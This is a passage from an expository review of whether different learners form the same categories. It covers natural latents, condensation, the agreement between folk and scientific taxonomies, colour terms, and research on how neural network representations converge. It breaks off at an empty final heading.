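Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue for such a list in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, based on how quickly children learn words. A child usually needs only a few examples of a new word, and sometimes just one. Suppose the child sees a million bits at any moment, about as much as a black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. There are 2^1,000,000 such pictures and, by the same count as for the ten attributes, 2^(2^1,000,000) possible categories.

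A yes/no label supplies at most one bit, so a child who began by treating all of these categories as equally likely would need 2^1,000,000 labels to find the right one. That number has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so nearly all the narrowing must happen before they hear it.

This argument doesn't explain what narrows the candidates. An inborn sense of similarity, as Quine described it, could narrow them somewhat. But children also learn "bicycle" quickly, and their ancestors were not selected for recognising bicycles. If a child already has a candidate concept for that word when they hear it, they probably got it from seeing bicycles.

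Suppose the child has already sorted what it has seen into about 1,000 groups. Choosing one of them takes only about 10 bits. If the groups didn't overlap, a single example would be enough, because the word would go with whichever group contained the example. But real groups overlap. A poodle is also a dog and an animal, so one example leaves several candidates, though few enough that the child can use the size principle to choose among them after two or three more examples.

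### Clusters in a space of properties

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests how a child could form such groups without labels. It treats every object as a point in a space with a dimension for each property an object could have. A robin that weighs 0.07 kilograms has 0.07 as its mass coordinate, and its DNA adds millions more coordinates. Heavier robins are also larger, so robins lie close to a line on a plot of mass against volume. If we plotted all the birds in the world, the robins, sparrows and pigeons would form tight clusters near one another, with the birds of prey close by and the penguins and ostriches further out.

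Like Boyd's, these clusters need no property that all members and only members have. Yudkowsky accepts "feathered flying things" as a definition of birds, although penguins don't fly, because the definition only has to lead the listener to the right cluster. He also insists that the birds were bunched together in this space first, and that people formed the category by noticing it.

However, the clusters depend on the choice of axes. For example, a sample might contain two fish that weigh 1 kilogram and two that weigh 2 kilograms, with one fish in each pair 30 centimetres long and the other 50. On a plot in kilograms and metres, fish of the same weight are 0.2 units apart and fish of the same length are 1 unit apart, so the fish group by weight. If the same fish are plotted in kilograms and centimetres, fish of the same weight are 20 units apart and fish of the same length are still 1 unit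 apart, so they group by length.

Using every possible property doesn't help. Mass, volume and density would each get a dimension, although any two of them determine the third, so bulk would count for more than it should. Someone who listed fifty aspects of an animal's shape and two of its ancestry would group dolphins with tuna. Yudkowsky concedes in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* that a space defined this way may be too vague to have a size. He plots the birds using distances that match, as closely as possible, how similar the birds look to people. This gives sensible clusters, but it brings back the learner's own sense of similarity, which the environment was supposed to replace.

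### Summaries that matter far away

Wentworth asks what someone would need to know about one part of the world to predict another, rather than measuring distances between objects. To predict when a kettle will boil, a person across the room needs to know how much water is in it, how hot the water is and how strong the heater is. The positions of the water molecules make no difference that anyone could predict from there.

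In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant far away. He observes that we can often choose chunks so that the summary is very short compared with the chunk, and he thinks science couldn't work as it does otherwise. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that most human concepts are summaries of this type, and that a wide range of learners, built in very different ways, arrive at approximately the same ones.

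Experiments on people and trained neural networks can partly test the second claim. Wentworth has also looked for a mathematical condition under which two learners would have to end up with the same summary.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state this condition in *Natural Latents* for a latent variable Λ and two or more parts of the world, X₁, X₂ and so on. The condition has two halves.

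- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, the parts give no further information about one another. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from any one of the parts alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Real cases rarely meet them exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error, measured in bits. For redundancy, the error for the first part is the entropy H(Λ | X₁), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we examine that part. The errors for the other parts are defined the same way.

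Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. If two small chunks of the gas aren't too close together and each contains a great many molecules, measuring either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. This is redundancy. Collisions scramble everything else, so once we know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other. This is mediation. The speed of one particular molecule fails the redundancy condition, because nobody could work it out from the other chunk.

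The bag with two biased coins shows why both conditions are needed. The coin's identity perfectly mediates between two tosses, but it isn't redundant, because a single toss leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. If each part is instead a batch of ten tosses, either batch alone reduces that uncertainty to about 0.003 bits, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

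Changing how we write down each part does not affect any of this, because the conditions depend only on information. A thermometer in Fahrenheit carries the same information as one in Celsius. The kilograms and centimetres that rearranged the four fish therefore no longer matter.

### Two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem connects the two conditions. If one variable mediates between the parts, and we can read a second variable off each part alone, then the first determines the second.

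Once the mediator's value is fixed, the two parts are independent. If the second variable could still be either "hot" or "cold", there would be some chance that the first part would give "hot" and the second "cold". But the two readings always agree, so only one reading is possible, and the mediator determines the second variable. If independence and agreement hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about the second variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

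A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since we can compute it from any other mediator. It is also the largest variable we can read off every part, since it determines every other such variable. If two people each find a natural latent over the same parts, each can compute theirs from the other's, so the two differ at most in notation.

In the second theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable that mediates between them. Alice doesn't know which variable Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that someone could work out hers from his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if hers is a natural latent.

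If Alice's latent variable is natural, the first theorem guarantees that it follows from Bob's, because Bob's is a mediator and we can read hers off each part. The converse assumes that Alice's variable follows from any mediator Bob might use. He could use a complete record of the first part, which is a mediator because someone who knows everything about the first part can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's variable therefore has to follow from the first part alone. Bob could equally use a complete record of the second part, so her variable also has to follow from that part alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

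Bob's clumsy choice also shows that the guarantee doesn't ensure he will use the concept. If he has stored the position and speed of every molecule in one chunk of gas, anybody can calculate the temperature from his records, but Bob may never have done so and may have no use for the idea. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect learners to arrive at natural latents themselves. A learner that has to send its predictions through a narrow channel will save room by passing on the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single observation will do best to track what all of them show. Both are natural latents. These reasons are sensible, but they are not part of either theorem.

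### Coin flips and irises

Wentworth and Lorell check the first theorem on a case they can calculate exactly. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, since the two batches nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so only biases within 0.03 of one half leave the median in doubt. Those biases make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and each leaves about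 1 bit of uncertainty.

By the theorem, the bias should determine the median to within about 0.12 bits, twice 0.058. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that a more careful derivation halves this bound. The median isn't a natural latent, though, because the two batches share information that it leaves out, such as whether a coin that mostly lands heads does so 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

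*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* had already tested the idea on real data, a standard set of four measurements from each of about 150 irises. An off-the-shelf program sorted the flowers into clusters without any labels. It ran twice from different starting points, as if Alice and Bob had each looked at the flowers, and the test measured how well each run's cluster labels predicted the other's.

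| Bits | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Information that a flower's label carries | 1.570 | 1.571 |
| Lost by ignoring each measurement in turn, added up | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about the label given all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Limit on the uncertainty given the other run's label | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Actual uncertainty given the other run's label | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Each run's limit is the sum of its losses in the second row and both runs' uncertainties in the third. The actual uncertainty is well below the limit. A label carries about as much information as a choice among three equally common clusters, and 0.22 bits is roughly the uncertainty that would remain if the two runs disagreed about 3 flowers in every 100.

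The two runs clearly found nearly the same clusters, but this was an easy test. Both used the same program on the same four measurements, which botanists had chosen because they help tell irises apart. The program also assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation holds perfectly in its model whether or not it holds in the flowers. In real irises, longer petals tend to be wider, even within a species. Strictly speaking, the limits don't apply here, because the two runs made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell had no way to allow for that.

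They acknowledge that a cluster label contains far too little information to represent the meaning of most everyday words. They also sketch a second model for solid objects, such as a teacup, and the verbs that go with them, such as "fall", but say it has big gaps.

### Where the theorems stop

Often no exact natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some quantity takes the same value in both parts with certainty, and the parts are independent once we know that value. Two tosses of a coin from the bag are plainly related, but they don't meet this condition. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so nothing about the first toss is certain to match anything about the second, except trivial facts such as that both are tosses.

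The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts, but Goodman's riddle is about two people whose predictions differ. Suppose someone knows that all the stones in a mine have the same colour, green or blue, and compares a batch examined before t with a batch examined after it. The colour of the mine is a natural latent over the two batches. A speaker of the grue language can describe the same fact as "the first batch is grue and the second bleen, or the reverse". Both descriptions give the same single bit, so the theory treats them as equivalent and doesn't have to settle which words are basic.

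But someone who expects emeralds to stay grue describes the stones differently from the jeweller and also makes different predictions about the second batch, so the theorems don't apply to the two of them. Natural latents can explain why people who expect the same future would sort it in the same way, but they give no reason to expect one future over another, so a learner still needs a bias for that.

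Finally, Alice and Bob have to divide the world into the same parts, even for an ordinary category such as "tiger". Either the front or back half of a tiger is enough to identify the species, but the species doesn't mediate between the halves, because they also share the animal's age, sex, size and health. A natural latent over the two halves would have to include all of that. To get something closer to "tiger", we have to compare whole animals, because what they share is what tigers in general are like.

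Whether a variable is a good natural latent also depends on how finely one divides the system into parts. Suppose a die with an unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. Any one roll gives very little information about the bias, but either half of the rolls gives a good estimate. The bias is therefore a poor natural latent over individual rolls, but becomes a good one when each half is treated as a single part.

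In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth accepts that the iris test assumed a shared set of measurements. Agreement about those measurements would also need explaining, perhaps in terms of simpler features, which would need explaining in turn. He is willing to stop at space and time. If all learners agree about which things are near which others, they can divide the world into small regions and build up from there, however each of them describes what is in a region.

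### The 2023 critique

Critics had pressed this point in a long 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier results. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of the origin, we can tell which side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant when we describe the pair by their positions. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then we can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant, although the particles are the same.

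Wentworth replied that the causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. On this view, a variable that mixes the states of five distant places makes no sense as a starting point, since nothing in a learner's observations would mix them that way. The critics weren't convinced, because the centre of mass of many particles depends on all of them and is about as reasonable a variable as any in physics.

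Wentworth seems right that a newborn's visual input comes in patches rather than centres of mass, and that is probably enough to supply candidate concepts such as "cup" and "dog". Whether it is enough for "debt" or "apology" is less clear, because these have no particular location.

The critics also objected that information isn't the same as understanding. Anyone can scramble a message in ways that nobody can undo in practice. A scrambled record of a temperature contains exactly as much information as the temperature, so Wentworth's mathematics treats the two as the same abstraction, yet a learner with one could do nothing with the other. Wentworth agreed completely and said that how learners encode their abstractions had become his main line of work, but the 2025 theorems still don't cover it.

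A spinning gear poses a milder form of the difficulty. Any patch of the gear is enough to determine both its speed of rotation, ω, and its temperature, T. The pair (ω, T) carries the same information as the pair (ω × T, ω ÷ T). The definition of a natural latent favours neither pair, so it can't explain why people have words for speed and temperature but not for their product and quotient. Wentworth thinks the abstractions learners use are roughly discrete, with clear gaps between them, which would also explain why people rarely confuse one another's meanings. The theorems don't establish this, though it may well be true.

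He conceded two further points. The first was that several of his early theorems held only at an infinite distance, whereas most useful facts matter at moderate distances. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems make real progress on this problem by giving explicit error limits for ordinary, finite systems. He also withdrew a claim that the shortness of the summaries was as good as proven, saying that he had been overexcited.

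The critics' last worry was the lack of experiments on what Wentworth himself calls an empirical hypothesis. He answered that he had run some small experiments on networks that recognize handwritten digits and was still working out exactly what to measure. That is a fair answer for a theory at an early stage, but the hypothesis still rests mainly on how plausible the examples are.

### Condensation

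Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is another attempt to specify which latent variables a learner should use. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk. The clerks know nothing themselves and rely on a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The problem is how to divide the information among the notebooks so that the clerks fetch as little text as possible.

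Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics or population dynamics. A full answer to either takes 10 pages, 4 of which are the same in both because both subjects use differential equations.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 16 | 16 |
| One notebook for each subject | 10 | 20 |
| Differential equations separately, plus one for each subject | 10 | 16 |

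Only the last arrangement, which gives differential equations their own notebook, is best for every visitor. Differential equations became a topic because two questions share them, not because anyone identified the topic for the clerks.

In Eisenstat's mathematics, the answers are variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is entropy. A notebook need not repeat what is in the more general notebooks that the clerk always fetches with it. In any arrangement, the clerk must fetch at least as much text as the joint entropy of the answers, which is the information they contain between them. An arrangement that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

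The simplicity prior rewards the shortest description of everything taken together, but one may have to unpack that whole description to learn anything from it. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the alternative "local relevance", which means that someone with a typical question can answer it by looking at a small part of what is stored. This seems closer to how people use categories, since they rarely need to reconstruct everything they have ever seen but often need to know whether a particular dog might bite.

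Eisenstat also has a theorem about agreement, which *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) compares with Wentworth and Lorell's. Suppose two people have each found a perfect condensation of the same variables. For any group of those variables, each person has a collection made up of the latent variable for exactly that group and all the more general ones above it. Each person can compute the other's collection from their own. An approximate version holds when the condensations are imperfect, though some of the information may end up in neighbouring latent variables.

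Natural latents are a special case of condensations. From a natural latent over some observations, we can build a condensation with one general notebook for the natural latent and one for the leftover details of each observation. From a condensation, we can always build a weaker kind of natural latent, which we can recover from all the observations but one, though not necessarily from each alone. We can get the full kind only if there is no further structure among smaller groups of the observations.

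Condensation adds that further structure. The same article describes a hypothetical page with 36 points scattered in four clusters, where the clusters form two pairs and all four have the same shape. A natural latent over all 36 points has to be a single variable. A condensation has a variable for the shape that all the points share, one for the position of each pair of clusters and one for the centre of each cluster. Ordinary categories are layered in a similar way, with poodles inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Condensation gives a slightly weaker guarantee than a natural latent does. Two people will agree about each layer taken together with everything above it, but they may divide the information between the layers differently.

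Perfect condensation is also a demanding ideal, because a single observation has to reveal every latent variable above it, much as redundancy requires. Clusters roughly meet this requirement, since one point gives a fair idea of where its cluster lies. In other cases, no condensation comes close to perfect. For example, two fair coin tosses give three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Each fact takes 1 bit and any two take 2 bits, but all three also take only 2, because any two determine the third. To reach the minimum for every set of questions, the notebook common to all three facts would have to contain minus one bit, which is impossible.

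Demski admires the theory but raises other doubts. He points out that condensation, like natural latents, ignores how hard information can be to use, because the clerks can calculate without limit or penalty. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, although the results depend on it. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerks could keep a separate notebook for each question and would have no reason to put shared information in its own notebook.

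According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory suggests too strongly that there is one correct way to represent the world, and would rather explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. But Demski notes that Eisenstat's own mathematics yields a correct set of latent variables, up to a change of notation, wherever a perfect condensation exists.

This view is correct only relative to the variables one starts from, which Demski suggests thinking of as the questions someone wants answered. The answers also have to vary, because a fact that never changes is background and gets no notebook. So the environment determines how the answers are related, but not which questions anyone asks. A cook who asks about flavour and a botanist who asks about ancestry could each condense what they know about garlic perfectly and still end up with different notebooks. The theorem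 gives no reason to expect otherwise, since they started from different questions.

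## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

The theorems about agreement concern learners who make the same predictions or ask the same questions. Real learners differ in their senses, experience and aims, so we can only find out whether they agree by comparing the categories they form. The oldest comparisons are between scientists and people who learned about plants and animals by living among them.

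### Birds in New Guinea

In 1928 the zoologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea and distinguished 137 species. The local hunters had 136 names for them, with only two drab warblers sharing a name. Mayr later cited this as evidence that species exist whether or not anyone classifies them, since he and the hunters had reached almost the same list for different reasons.

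In the 1960s Jared Diamond tested whether the Fore, another people of New Guinea, could apply their bird names to unfamiliar species, rather than only recall names they had memorized. He took seven Fore men to an area with 103 bird species they didn't know and asked which of the birds at home each species most resembled. For 91 of the 103, the men chose the group that zoologists also consider closest.

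The agreement was weaker for plants. Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven (1974) compared the plant names of Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico with botanists' species. Of 471 basic names, 291 matched a single species. Another 163 covered more than one species, and 17, mostly names for cultivated plants, covered only part of one.

People also agree less about broader categories. The Kalam of New Guinea put bats in the same category as flying birds but leave out the cassowary, a flightless bird as tall as a person. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer attributed the cassowary's exclusion partly to its odd anatomy and partly to its special place in Kalam ritual and kinship.

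Boyd's account explains most of this pattern. Birds of different species in one valley rarely interbreed, so there are few intermediate birds, and anyone who looks closely will find the same gaps between species. Learners have more choice in how they group species into larger classes, because a parrot shares flight with bats and feathers with cassowaries.

### Colour words

The wavelength of visible light varies continuously from red to violet, without gaps like those between species. If people agreed on categories only where the world has divisions, the range of colours each word covers should vary freely between languages.

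Speakers of different languages categorise colours in similar ways. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of 20 languages to pick the best examples of their basic colour words from 329 coloured chips, and the choices fell into 11 small regions. Most of these speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English, which may have influenced their choices. Researchers therefore surveyed about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Kay and Terry Regier (2003) found that the colour words of these languages clustered more tightly than in any of 1,000 randomised versions of the data.

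Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) took the boundaries between color words in 110 languages and shifted each language's set around the hue circle. For 82 of the languages, the real boundaries were better than any of the shifted ones at keeping similar shades under one word and dissimilar shades under different words.

Languages still differ in how many colour words they have and where the borders between colours fall. Many have one word for both green and blue. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour words and no border between green and blue. Jules Davidoff, Ian Davies and Debi Roberson (1999) found that Berinmo speakers were better at telling two shades apart from memory when a Berinmo border separated them than when only the English border between green and blue did. English speakers did better across the English border.

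The agreement about colour probably comes largely from the eye. People see colour by comparing signals from three types of cone cell, and they find some neighbouring shades much easier to tell apart than others. Many birds have a fourth type. As the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, plumage that looks bland to us may contain stark contrasts for them. Animals with four types could therefore agree with one another about colour but disagree with us.

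Mayr and the New Guinea hunters also had the same kind of eyes and brain. We would expect them to agree about birds if species are real, but also if human perception favoured those groupings for some other reason. Artificial neural networks offer a further test, because researchers can train them on different data, with different designs and for different tasks.

### How to compare two networks

A trained network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit in a layer. This list is the network's *representation* of the input. Comparing two networks' lists number by number makes no sense, because the seventh unit in one has no particular connection with the seventh unit in the other. Researchers instead measure how similar each network's representations of different inputs are to one another, then compare those similarities across networks.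 The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

One way to test whether two networks have learned similar categories is to compare which inputs they represent as close together. Suppose the three inputs closest to "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one network, and "wolf", "cat" and "cow" in another. The networks share two of the three neighbours, so they score 2/3 for "dog". Their *neighbour overlap* is the average of this score over all inputs.

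The same method can compare a network that processes only pictures with one that processes only text, as long as each picture has a caption. It checks whether pictures that are neighbours in the first network have captions that are neighbours in the second.

A second method, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), uses the strength of every similarity, not just the list of nearest neighbours. It takes a table for each network of how similar every input is to every other, and measures how well the two tables match, much as a correlation would, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks can have high neighbour overlap but low CKA if the same inputs are close together in both, but how close they are differs.

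### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever the networks' training data and objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only through the shadows it casts on a wall. The pictures and text used to train networks correspond to these shadows.

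"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more. It also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher its neighbour overlap with the vision models. Language models with higher overlap also tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

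The highest overlap between vision and language networks was about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that should count as strong or weak. A score of 0.16 means that the two networks share, on average, 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated networks would share about 0.1, which is a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The overlap is far too large to be coincidence, but most of the neighbours still differ.

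Huh and colleagues offer several explanations for the trend. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that can do many tasks. A larger network can also compute more functions, so if there is a best representation, two large networks are more likely to find it than two small ones. They admit that the hypothesis is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch can reveal an object's shape, for instance, but not its colour.

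Networks trained on the same pictures could agree because they learned the same quirks of those pictures. As Quanta Magazine explains, agreement between networks trained on different data is therefore better evidence about the world, and agreement between vision and language models is better still.

Even the pictures and captions may make agreement between learners too easy to find. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist who advised three of the hypothesis's four proponents, says Wikipedia's captions are designed to contain much the same information as its pictures. He says most of what we see is hard to put into words, which is why people go to an art museum instead of reading the catalogue.

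Another objection is conceptual. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across pictures and text but considers the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

### What survived correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić make a more damaging criticism in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They show that the measurements can make large networks look more alike simply because they are large.

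The number of units in a layer, its *width*, has a large effect on CKA. Let X and Y be the two networks' representations of n inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each of d units, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Now suppose that both networks produce nothing but independent random noise, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

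- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, so its square averages n, and the numerator is about n·d².
- XᵀX has d entries of about n on its diagonal. Its other entries, about d² of them, have squares that average n. The sum of squares is therefore about n²·d + n·d², and the same holds for YᵀY.
- The ratio is about d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two sources of pure noise score about 0.5 with 1,024 units and about 0.89 with 8,192. Chance scores are lower in real networks because their units are correlated, but they still rise with width. Chance neighbour overlap stays at about 0.01 at any width.

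Deeper networks also get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and the highest of 900 chance scores will be well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by randomly reassigning the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real relationship between them, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and set a threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the resulting scores exceed. They then convert a raw score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

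They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares the overall shapes of the two sets of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that as networks get better, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news release from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work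 was done, reports that Huh's group responded constructively.

The correction seems sound, and it barely changes the neighbour result that Huh and colleagues relied on for pictures and captions. But the language models in the sample, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest models of 2026.

Researchers still dispute whether the agreement is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs and depends on distances. To separate these two differences, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links, and counted the links that two models' trees shared.

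This measure covers the whole set of inputs but, like neighbour overlap, records only which ones are connected. After the shuffling correction, it still rose with the models' ability. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened, and the trend flattened as the requirement became stricter. The same happened with neighbours. This suggests that, at both scales, the models are similar in which inputs they relate to each other but differ in how closely they relate them.

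*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly in their broad layout and less in their local neighbourhoods, which seems to conflict with the previous comparison. The results may be compatible, because this paper compares language models with one another and not with vision models, and it uses different measures.

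*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to organise these findings by ranking the possible criteria for agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic claim is the strongest, and neighbour overlap, the evidence for that claim, is one of the weakest.

The weak criterion may be enough for categories. Mayr and the hunters only needed to agree on which birds belong together, not on how different a parrot is from a pigeon.

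### Molecules and materials

Scientific models allow a similar test in a field where the underlying laws are well known. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms.

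Models given different kinds of input had clearly related representations of small molecules. For proteins, the agreement between models given the amino acid sequence and models given the folded shape was nearly twice as strong. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the most accurate model.

The study came before the shuffling correction, but it used up to 50,000 structures from each dataset and only one layer from each model, which should limit both kinds of inflation. Gröger and colleagues also applied the correction to its main measure in vision and language, and the trend there remained.

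Which models were most alike depended on whether the inputs were familiar. Most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on crystals and other inorganic materials. On such materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design. On large, unfamiliar molecules, the reverse was true. Nearly all the models did badly on these molecules, and in similar ways, with representations that left out much of the chemistry.

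Models that were wrong about the unfamiliar molecules still agreed with one another, so a high similarity score can't show by itself that the models have found a real division in chemistry. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately, but its representations were unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it had learned something too specific to small molecules, and it did do worse than a leading rival on a more varied test.

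### Agreement on the problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report something similar for language models. They gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 models, with two larger ones as a check. The models' representations were more alike on the problems most models failed (average CKA 0.897) than on those most models solved (0.830). If models converged because they represent reality better, they should be most alike on the problems they solve.

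These scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang didn't apply the shuffling correction. Networks with 2,000 units per layer would score about 0.91 on 200 problems by the formula for noise, even if they had nothing in common. Neighbour overlap, which width doesn't inflate, showed the same difference, at 0.645 against 0.584. But the pattern was clear for only two of the four subjects. The difference was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

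Their comparison with untrained networks is more important. Training made the models less alike, since copies with random internal weights had a neighbour overlap of 0.592, while the trained models had 0.435.

Shuffling wouldn't remove this kind of similarity, because it comes from the inputs and the networks' shared design, not from chance. Two questions with nearly the same wording will produce nearly the same numbers in almost any network, trained or not.

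This casts doubt on comparisons between language models that read the same text. It is much less of a problem when comparing a vision model with a language model, because pictures and captions share no wording or pixels. There is no obvious reason why an untrained vision model and an untrained language model would both group two photographs of lighthouses together.

Usama and Chang also found that the models were far more alike in their earlier layers (CKA of 0.875) than in the later layers that prepare an answer (CKA of 0.274). Two learners can therefore sort their inputs similarly but use them differently.

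*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures based on correlation can't solve the *disjunction problem*. If a network responds in the same way to dogs and to the wolves it sees at dusk, its representation could be of dogs, in which case it is wrong about the wolves, or of "dogs or wolves at dusk", in which case it makes no mistake. Even if two networks agree on every test picture, their agreement doesn't settle which it is. This is very close to the problem of green and grue. Neighbour overlap shows that two networks group the test inputs alike, but they might extend those groups differently to other inputs.

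### Convergence without joints

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, introduced in May 2026, accepts that learners often reach the same categories but questions the usual explanation. It compares learning with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all had to swim fast. Their shape is a good solution for an animal with a backbone, but squid, which also hunt in the sea and have no backbone, evolved a quite different one.

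On this view, learners converge when they have similar data, senses, memory limits and tasks. Some of these conditions hold for almost all learners, while others hold only for some. Any learner with limited memory gains by treating an apple as one object with a position and a speed rather than as about 10²⁵ separate atoms. But people deal mostly with things about a metre across that change over seconds, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Visitors from another planet would probably have arithmetic and the idea of a solid object, but they would be less likely to have "chair" or "promise" unless they had studied us.

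The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that learners will agree, but it attributes the agreement to summaries that exist in the world. Under the convergent version, natural latents account for some of the agreement, but agreement among similar learners is not evidence that every shared category comes from natural latents. This version also predicts that agreement may break down when the learner's design, objective or circumstances change.

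One reply is that these pressures are also facts about the world. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats and insects because physics allows only a few ways of flying, so their convergence reflects how air behaves. Likewise, if every learner with limited memory has to treat apples as objects, then the category "object" reflects how matter holds together.

This reply works well for pressures that every learner faces, but less well for those that only some face. The people who wrote the internet can see and sit down, which is a fact about the world but not about tigers or stars. A network could learn our categories for tigers and stars from our descriptions, including any categories that only suit us. So the two sides can accept the same results from present-day networks and still disagree about how far learners with less in common will agree.

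### Patterns that only networks use

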